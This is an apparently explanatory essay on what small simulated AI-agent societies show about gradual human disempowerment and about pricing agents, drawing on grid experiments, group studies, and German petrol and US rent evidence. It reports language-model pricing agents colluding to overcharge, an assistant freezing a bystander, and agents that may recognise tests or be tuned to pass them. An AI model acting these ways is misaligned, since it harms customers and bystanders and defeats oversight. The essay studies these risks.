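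The third is reversibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Researchers can measure this by having people try to take back a delegated decision. They should test this late in a run as well as at the start, because people may come to rely on an AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI adviser gains control as its user stops second-guessing it, which a test at the start would miss.

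### Influence measured in bits

Empowerment is a more general measure of how much an actor's choices determine what happens later. It is the mutual information between choices and later states, meaning how much knowing the choice helps to predict the state:

I = Σ p(a, s) × log₂[p(s | a) / p(s)]

Here a is the choice, s is the later state, and the sum covers every combination of the two.

Suppose a mayor is equally likely to ask for a park or a car park. If the town always builds what she asks for, her empowerment is 1 bit. If it does so 75% of the time, her empowerment is

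0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits

If the town builds each half the time whatever she asks for, it is zero.

Empowerment does not measure whether people get what they want. A town that always built the opposite of what the mayor requested would also give her 1 bit of empowerment, although its responsiveness would be negative. Recent studies also calculate empowerment from the choices an actor actually makes, so a mayor who always asked for a park would score zero even if the town would have built the car park had she asked for it.

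Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) measured the empowerment of AI agents, not of people, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their method compares embeddings of text descriptions of states, because counting how often each action leads to each state works badly when many sentences can describe the same state. On two text-based puzzles where they could also calculate empowerment exactly, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the exact values.

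An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, while one that could move the boxes had much more. Agents with more empowerment tended to perform better, including in web browsing and tool use. This doesn't show that people lose influence as agents gain it, since a good assistant may increase both. But researchers could use the same method to measure the empowerment of people in a simulated society.

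### Assistants and bystanders

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured the empowerment of simulated people. A user, a bystander and an AI assistant shared a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals. The assistant learned by trial and error to help the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and acting on it.

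The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Increase the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

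Most of these figures don't support Yang and colleagues' description of the loss of bystander empowerment as a general phenomenon. Their definition counts any decrease, so an assistant that was as likely to help bystanders as to harm them would score 50%. Only the 96% figure is far above that, and it comes from assistants that repeatedly froze the bystander, perhaps because they treated its movements as interference with the user's goal. Assistants with the same power but the other objective scored 27%, which is good evidence that the objective matters.

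The random assistant is also an odd baseline because it moves boxes too. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left it there. A random assistant might have freed the bystander by accident, so leaving it trapped counted as reducing its influence.

When the researchers trained assistants to increase both people's empowerment, bystanders gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where they had previously lost, but users did worse at reaching their goals. The experiment doesn't test Kulveit and colleagues' main claim, because the simulated people followed fixed route-planning rules and no institution depended on them. It does show that helping one person can unintentionally reduce another's influence. Unequal bargaining agents can have the same effect by moving money from one person to another.

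### Groups of people and AI agents

The closest test with real people is an experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. The 24 members of each group all described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, the program paired members at random, showed them each other's sentences and paid them more for more similar sentences. Participants knew that some partners might be AI but not how many.

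On a scale where 1 means that all descriptions have the same meaning, final agreement was about 0.70 with no agents, 0.75 with three, 0.53 with eight, 0.59 with 12 and 0.73 with 18. Groups with three and 18 agents reached similar agreement, but on different kinds of description. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle" and "square" with 18. People were less satisfied with the final description in the groups with 18 agents.

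In all three groups with eight or more agents, people's wording moved further towards the agents' wording than the agents' moved towards theirs. In the group with 18 agents, this may have little to do with AI, because people earned more by matching their partners, and most of their partners wrote about triangles. A group in which 18 people had secret instructions to describe geometric shapes would show how much influence any majority has. The group with eight agents is more informative because the agents were a minority.

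Chen and colleagues write that the eight agents contributed 60.7% of the final words, but that score adjusts for the size of each side, so 50% would mean equal influence per member. A score of 60.7% corresponds to agents making roughly 44% of the early uses of those words, which is still more than their one-third share of the group.

Judging by the participant numbers, there was also only one group for each share of agents, so chance differences between groups could explain part of the pattern. The weak agreement with eight agents is better supported, because two more groups with differently instructed agents also agreed poorly. But agreement reached 0.73 in a group with eight agents running on a smaller model, so the effect depends on the model.

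Unlike Qiu and colleagues' simulation of opinion lock-in, this experiment measured the influence of real people. But nobody's income depended on the agents' work, and the experiment ended before people had a chance to recover their influence. Removing the agents after round 40 would have shown whether people returned to their own descriptions.

### Models that assume the feedback

Other studies of disempowerment use equations instead of agents. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models institutions that favour visible crises over less visible long-term risks and hand more and more decisions to AI. C is people's capacity to challenge the AI's recommendations, and it changes each year according to

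C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

where D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 if people's capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. If D and U are both 1, capacity falls by 17% a year, to about 6% of its starting level after 15 years.

Nothing in this equation can make capacity rise. Sahoo tried slower and faster rates of decline, found that capacity passed a point of no return after anywhere from 8 to 50 years, and concluded that such a point exists whatever the rates. But none of these runs included any recovery. If training and hiring restored 5% of the lost capacity each year, capacity would level off at about 23% instead of falling toward zero. The model assumes institutions don't do this, so it doesn't test whether they would.

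*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) has a similar limitation. It defines people's economic power as their share of labour income and assumes that wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, so the collapse in economic power follows from its assumptions. Its definition also means that someone who lives comfortably on dividends has no economic power.

Such models help researchers work out what a feedback loop would do if it existed, but testing whether it exists requires a simulation in which the participants are free to respond differently.

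### A possible experiment

A simulated town could have 20 people, 20 jobs and an assembly with 20 votes. Companies sell goods and pay taxes, and each month the assembly divides the tax revenue between clinics and computing. Clinics make human workers more productive and computing does the same for AI workers, so clinics bring in less revenue as AI workers take over the jobs. Assembly members see how much revenue each brings in but may vote for clinics anyway. Companies can spend their profits on messages to members, so they can use economic power to influence politics.

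AI agents start with two of the jobs and two of the votes. An agent that takes over a job earns money for its company, and the person it replaces lives on a payment from the town. An agent that takes over a person's vote represents that person, who tells it each month what they want. The experiment would compare four versions over 40 months. The last column contains invented results to show how to read real ones.

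| Version | AI share of jobs | AI share of votes | Final responsiveness of the assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Stays at 10% | Stays at 10% | 0.8 |
| Market | Rises to 80% | Stays at 10% | 0.6 |
| Assembly | Stays at 10% | Rises to 80% | 0.5 |
| Both | Rises to 80% | Rises to 80% | 0.1 |

At the start and again after month 40, the program would copy the town. In one copy, people would suddenly want clinics to get 20 percentage points more of the budget. If clinics' share six months later were 16 of those 20 points higher than in the other copy, responsiveness would be 0.8. In the invented results, the market version loses 0.2 of responsiveness compared with the control, and the assembly version loses 0.3. The version with both loses 0.7, more than the 0.5 expected if the effects simply added up, which would suggest that the losses reinforce each other.

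The shock would also make people want to spend an extra 20 percentage points of their budget on food. If people account for 40% of all spending, food's share of total sales should rise by about 8 percentage points. A smaller rise would mean people had lost more influence over the market than their lower incomes could explain.

To test whether people can regain lost influence, researchers would run the unshocked copy for another ten months and offer people a bonus for every job and vote that returned to a person. Each return would need a majority in the assembly, where AI agents would also vote. A fifth version could replace the townspeople with human outsiders instead of AI agents, to test whether it matters that the replacements are AI.

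Language models could play the townspeople in a first round, but they have predicted people's choices poorly in games with real money. A second round should therefore use real participants and pay them according to how the town spends its budget. Researchers would then know what the participants wanted and could change it by changing the payments. They couldn't copy towns of real people, so they would compare towns that received the shock with towns that didn't.

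Before starting, the researchers should state what would count against the hypothesis. With at least 20 towns per version and several AI models, one reasonable standard would be that the assembly's responsiveness stays within 0.1 of the control's when AI agents hold 80% of the jobs and votes, and that people regain most of those jobs and votes when they try. If responsiveness fell in the version with both changes, but by no more than the sum of the two separate losses, the result would count only against mutual reinforcement.

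## What would justify carrying a result from a small simulated society to the real economy?

A result from a simulated society carries over to the real economy if the process behind it also operates there and nothing stronger works against it. Collusive pricing has the best support so far, because one study of German petrol stations and another of American apartment rents found related patterns, though neither tested language models. No comparable real-world evidence supports the stories about simulated towns that collapse.

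### What each claim demands

People use simulations to support claims of very different strength. The table sets out four claims about language-model agents that set prices.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| They can overcharge without being told to | One well-documented case, in a set-up that a firm might use |
| Adopting them pushes prices up | Runs that agree across reasonable designs, and signs that the same process works in real markets |
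| They raise prices by 10% | All of the above, and measurements of the real market's customers, sellers and software |
| They will raise prices by 10% before 2030 | All of the above, and a forecast of adoption and of how firms and governments will respond |

Fish and colleagues' experiment is enough to support the first claim. The second needs more evidence, because a process can push an outcome one way while other effects move it the other way. If pricing agents raise a shop's margin from 0.47 to 0.55 but also cut its costs from 1.00 to 0.80, the price falls from 1.47 to 1.35 even though the agents have weakened competition.

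To predict the size of an effect in the real economy, researchers have to adjust for differences between the simulated markets and the real ones. Suppose agents raise prices by 20% where customers rarely compare sellers and by 5% where they usually do. A simulation with equal numbers of both kinds of market would show an average rise of 12.5%. But if customers usually compare sellers in 90% of real markets and rarely do in the rest, the predicted average rise should be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

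*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains why this correction may not be enough. The correction assumes that comparison shopping restrains prices as much in the real market as in the simulation. That would be wrong if real customers used shopping agents that accept the first offer. It also assumes that the same process exists in both places, which would be wrong if real managers overruled every price rise.

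Predicting that an effect will occur by a certain date adds further uncertainties. Suppose there is a 60% chance that most sellers in some market will use these agents by 2030, a 50% chance that this would raise prices by 10% if nobody intervened, and a 70% chance that nobody will intervene. The chance of all three is 21%. A simulation of sellers helps to estimate only the second probability, the effect on prices.

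### The extrapolator's circle

We seem to need to know how a real market works before we can tell whether a simulated one resembles it in the ways that matter, but then we wouldn't need the simulation. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews Steel's book and suggests that research on language models faces the same problem.

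Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a process where the two cases are likely to differ. Aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. Testing them on people would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. They found that mice have a very effective way of neutralizing it that rats and humans lack. This let them conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing every step from poison to tumour in people.

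It is most useful to compare the simulation with the real economy at a late stage that every effect must pass through. When sellers sustain collusion by threatening to punish price cuts, one such stage is the response to a cut. If real pricing agents never respond more harshly than immediate profit would justify, threats aren't keeping their prices high, even if they did in the simulation.

Khosrowi doubts that this method helps much with new policies. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining cancers in people who had already been exposed, whereas policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried in that place. Suppose a government plans to give out free bed nets to prevent malaria in a region where nobody has received one. No local statistics can show whether people would sleep under the nets or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests asking residents and local experts,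 who may know the answer even though their reports are imperfect.

An economy of AI agents presents the same difficulty, but researchers can test the exact agent, with the same model, instructions and tools, before it sets any real prices. This is like the aflatoxin researchers' tests on human cells outside the body. The test leaves uncertainty about the agent's surroundings, including its customers, its rivals and the manager who can overrule it. Researchers could follow Khosrowi's advice by asking managers when they would step in.

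### Laboratory markets and changing rules

Economists who run experiments with people have debated similar questions for decades. Vernon Smith, a pioneer of such experiments, used the word "parallelism" for the principle that regularities found in laboratory markets also hold outside them where similar conditions apply. Critics can object that conditions are never quite similar, but they should name the difference that matters so that researchers can add it to the experiment. For example, if a critic says that simulated sellers collude only because they never run out of stock, researchers can limit their stock and check whether they still collude.

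Steven Levitt and John List argued that people may behave differently in a laboratory because somebody is watching, the stakes are small and the participants volunteered. They were mainly concerned with measures of generosity and fairness. But experimenters can vary the stakes and the degree of observation, and the direction of an effect may carry over even when its size does not. Language-model agents don't volunteer, but firms select them, and some agents may recognize that they are being tested.

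Robert Lucas argued that even in good data from the real economy, a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. Steel discusses a similar problem, and Trott retells one of his examples. A government irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first nearly everyone gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their neighbours. This hurt wages and customs such as village feasts, which landowners had used to secure labour for the next harvest. A forecast based on how the village worked before the project would have missed these losses.

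The usual reply to Lucas is to model people's goals and constraints instead of their past behaviour, then work out what they would do under the new rule. Language-model agents suit this approach because they can respond to a rule nobody programmed them to follow. Garra's pricing agents, for instance, charged less once a penalty made high prices unprofitable. But a firm facing a new penalty might also rewrite its agent's instructions or buy a different agent. A simulation that keeps the instructions fixed would leave out that response.

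### Petrol stations in Germany

The simulations of pricing agents make some predictions that economists can check. A seller with no rivals should gain nothing from software that weakens competition. Prices should rise most when every seller in a market uses such software, and sellers should respond quickly to rivals' price cuts.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tested these predictions at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. There is no public record of which stations adopted it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list four measures: the number of price changes per day, the speed of reaction to rivals, and the responses to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted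 as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore compared brands by how many of their stations had adopted it, since headquarters can encourage adoption whatever the local manager is like. From this comparison, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. A brand could have made other changes at the same time, which would bias the estimate.

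That bias would not easily explain the other results. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. Stations in those markets became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Ordinary competition would give a seller reason to follow both cuts and rises, so this pattern is better evidence of collusion than the price movements in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

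In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues also report that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. This delay is consistent with the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, in which Q-learning programs learned slowly. The draft's data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins for a market where all the stations had adopted by mid-2017.

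The petrol market also illustrates Lucas's point. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time so that drivers can find the cheapest petrol. Clark and Ershov point out that the same data let pricing software learn from rivals' prices and monitor them perfectly. The rule was meant to increase competition between stations but may have made it easier for software to suppress it.

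The estimated effect of algorithmic pricing on petrol stations' margins changed as the research progressed. In markets where both stations adopted it, margins rose by 28% in Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft and by 38% in their 2021 draft. A later estimate, for markets with two or three stations, was almost 40%. Every version found that margins rise when all the stations in a market adopt algorithmic pricing. The 38% increase came with a price rise of only 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

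### Apartment rents in the United States

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used private information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors exchanged sensitive information. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

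Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements don't establish collusion. The defendants who settled with renters deny wrongdoing, and the federal settlement doesn't require RealPage to admit any. The economic evidence therefore matters more here than the outcome of the lawsuits.

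Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Pricing software might change rents by helping each landlord respond faster to the market, or by recommending the rents that maximize the landlords' combined profit. Both would raise rents in a boom, but only faster responses would lower them in a recession. Landlords who used the software charged less than others between 2008 and 2010 and more between 2014 and 2016, so faster responses were part of the explanation.

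Calder-Wang and Kim also looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If users had only responded faster, rents and occupancy would have moved in the same direction. But higher costs could also produce this pattern. They therefore estimated how renters respond to rents and calculated what landlords' costs would have to be under each explanation. Under the right explanation, those costs should not vary with factors that have no reason to affect them. This test favoured joint profit maximization among users of the same software, but not between users of two competing products.

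Even with detailed data from a real market, estimates of how much coordination raised rents vary nearly threefold. Coordination added an estimated $25 a month to the rent of each apartment in 2019, across about 4.2 million apartments. In slides from the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim give $53 and warn that the study is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". A White House estimate was $70, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* (2024), a report by the housing advocacy group NLIHC. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) explains that this estimate also covers only coordination and not the software's other effects. Different years may account for some of the gap.

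The reason for the higher rents is also unsettled. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooling information can change prices without collusion. For example, a landlord may raise the rent after learning from others' data that demand is strong.

### From older software to language models

Both field studies support the claim that pricing software can weaken competition when competitors use it together, but their results on mixed markets fit the simulations less well. Margins in Germany did not change when only some stations adopted the software, whereas Keppo and colleagues' unequal pairs of language models still charged 7% to 10% more than the competitive price. The rent study found no clear coordination between users of different products, which is closer to Keppo and colleagues' result for a language model paired with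 a fixed Q-learner, where prices were 2% above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues tested a different process from the one alleged in the RealPage case. Their agents ran separately and saw only each other's prices, while RealPage allegedly combined landlords' private data in one system. Tian's simulation is closer to the allegations, because one optimizer gave both sellers the same advice. Nobody knows whether neighbouring stations in the German study used the same software. If they did, a common supplier could have coordinated them, and their behaviour would be weaker evidence about agents that learn to collude separately.

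Unlike older software, language models don't need a year of learning in the market, so a competition authority that waited for a long learning period could miss overcharging. It would also be wrong to assume that every language model overcharges, because Garra's agents didn't when their prompt encouraged undercutting.

The field evidence is therefore a good reason to expect that language-model sellers could raise real prices, but not a basis for predicting by how much. In Keppo and colleagues' simulation, two patient agents raised the price from 1.47 to 1.80. With a cost of 1, their margin rose by 70%, compared with almost 40% at the petrol stations. We can't use either figure to predict what would happen in a market for hotel rooms.

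Nobody has yet published a comparable field study of language models that set prices. Keppo and colleagues say firms started using them too recently to produce enough public data, although Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI for some domestic fares. Predicting the effect of language models is the harder task that Khosrowi describes, because the change has barely begun, whereas researchers explaining petrol margins were looking for the cause of something that had already happened.

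### A simulated town that collapsed

Agents in Emergence World can die from lack of energy, and the simulation's long run and live weather don't make those deaths any more likely to have a counterpart in the real world. Its makers nonetheless call it the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world, according to Live Science, and argue that most tests of agents are like short exams in comparison.

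It is fairly clear that some agents died because they failed to recharge, but much less clear what conditions make this likely. Agents might neglect recharging more when they have many other tasks, or less when they get a reminder, but the published comparison varied neither workload nor reminders. Without predictions about when agents will fail this way, a researcher wouldn't know which real businesses to examine.

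The nearest equivalent in a business is probably an agent that fails to renew a licence or pay for its own computing. A person would usually notice and restart it. When the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop lost money, the company gave it a newer model and better tools instead of letting the shop close. A real failure could still be expensive, but it would probably interrupt a service rather than wipe out a society.

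The town's more limited finding is that agents can neglect an essential task. Companies could test this by recording how often unattended agents miss a payment while they have money in their accounts. They could also give half of these agents a reminder and compare the two groups. They could not similarly test the claim that societies made up of one company's models collapse, because no real society runs under the town's rules.

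### What small societies leave out

Most of these simulations omit things that would change the outcome in a real economy. The table gives the likely direction of error when a simulation predicts a harm such as overcharging.

| Missing feature | The simulated harm is probably | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Too large | Courts and regulators can stop a practice or make it costly |
| Entry and exit | Too large or too small | New sellers may undercut the old ones, but bankruptcies leave fewer sellers |
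| Capital | Too large where capacity is fixed | Sellers with no spare capacity already compete little, so coordination adds less |
| Human resistance | Too large | Customers leave, managers overrule agents and voters demand bans |
| Selection of agents by firms | Too small if the harm is profitable | Firms keep the agents that earn the most |
| Scale | Too large or too small | More sellers make collusion harder, but more copies of one model can share an error |
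| Years of time | Too small at first | Some effects take months to appear, though people can also respond to them |
| Newer models | Too large or too small | New models may lose old faults or gain new abilities |

Legal action is often slow. Landlords were using rent software by 2005, but the wave of lawsuits against RealPage began only in 2022. Clark and Ershov also note that in most countries, a firm that independently adopts pricing software does not break competition law, even if high prices follow. A simulation without courts may therefore exaggerate the harm from a shared-data scheme like the one alleged against RealPage, but its predictions about tacit collusion may need little correction.

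The point about capital comes from work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, described by PYMNTS. If one landlord raises the rent and the building next door is full, tenants can't move there. The landlord can charge a high rent without coordinating with other landlords, and coordinating wouldn't raise it much further. Most of the pricing experiments let sellers serve as many customers as they like, so they may exaggerate how much coordination would raise prices in markets like housing.

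People can resist a harm only if they notice it. After lawsuits and press coverage drew attention to rent algorithms, San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis moved to bar landlords from using them, as ProPublica reported. But Anthropic's employees rated their deals as equally fair whether they had the strong agent or the weak one. Resistance will probably reduce a visible harm much more than one spread over many small purchases.

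How firms choose their agents may matter more than anything else in the table. Suppose 20% of firms in an industry begin with agents that keep prices high, and half of the remaining firms switch to such agents each year because they earn more. The share rises to 60% after one year and 80% after two, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Firms will also replace agents that lose them money, such as a purchasing agent that forgets to pay its bills. Simulations with a fixed set of agents are therefore likely to understate harms that are profitable for firms and overstate failures that cost them money.

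These errors don't reliably cancel out. If a simulation produces an overcharge of 20%, a researcher can't turn that figure into a forecast by subtracting a little for law and adding a little for selection. It is better to add the missing features to the simulation one at a time, starting with the one most likely to reverse the conclusion.

### Are toy societies worthless?

A small simulated society can be useful for producing predictions to test in the real economy, even if its prices don't carry over. Calvano and colleagues' simulated market suggested that learning could take a long time and that sellers would respond to price cuts, so a field study of German gasoline stations checked for both. If stations without competitors had gained just as much from the pricing software, that would have counted against the explanation the simulations had suggested.

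The opposite mistake is to treat a simulation as a forecast of what will happen once firms deploy agents. Economists with data on thousands of real petrol stations and apartment buildings still can't settle the size of an effect that has already occurred, so a simulated market with two sellers can't settle the size of a future one. Making the simulation more lifelike doesn't solve this. Ye and colleagues warn that a simulation can repeatedly produce the same plausible pattern while the process behind it differs from run to run. If so, we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone interfered with that process.

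### From a simulation to a monitored market

Researchers could run a series of tests, each replacing more of the simulated market with real parts. Pricing agents for small shops are a useful example because the harm they could do is measurable and limited.

The first test would be a simulation using the agents that shops plan to buy. Researchers would vary the prompts, models and number of sellers, force one seller to cut its price, and publish a prediction before moving to the next test. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that keep prices high by punishing price cuts. A firm could tune its agent to pass a known test, so the authority should keep some scenarios secret.

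The second test would add human customers, who would shop with money they could keep, and human shopkeepers, who would earn a share of the profits and could overrule their agents. Project Deal's participants all worked for the company that made the agents, so this test should recruit ordinary customers and shopkeepers instead. It should also run long enough to show whether they notice high prices and do something about them.

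A live pilot in real shops could follow. It should assign the agents to whole towns at random, because the effect may appear only when all the local competitors use them. Suppose each town has two shops, and margins rise by 40% if both adopt the agents but otherwise stay the same. If the pilot instead assigned agents to one shop in ten at random, an adopter's rival would also have them only 10% of the time, so the average rise among adopters would be 4%. The pilot would then greatly understate the effect of every shop using the agents.

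If margins typically vary between towns by 10 percentage points, such a pilot would need roughly 64 towns with the agents and 64 without to detect an average rise of 5 points. The organizers should agree in advance on a price rise that would end the trial, and they should refund customers who overpaid.

If the pilot found no serious harm, more towns could adopt the agents at different times, so researchers could keep comparing early adopters with later ones. Shops would report which model and supplier they used and keep records of prices, instructions and messages between agents. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use, which would have answered the main question the German study left open. The authority would also need to repeat the first test whenever a supplier replaced its model, because shops that passed with one model could all be running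 another a month later.
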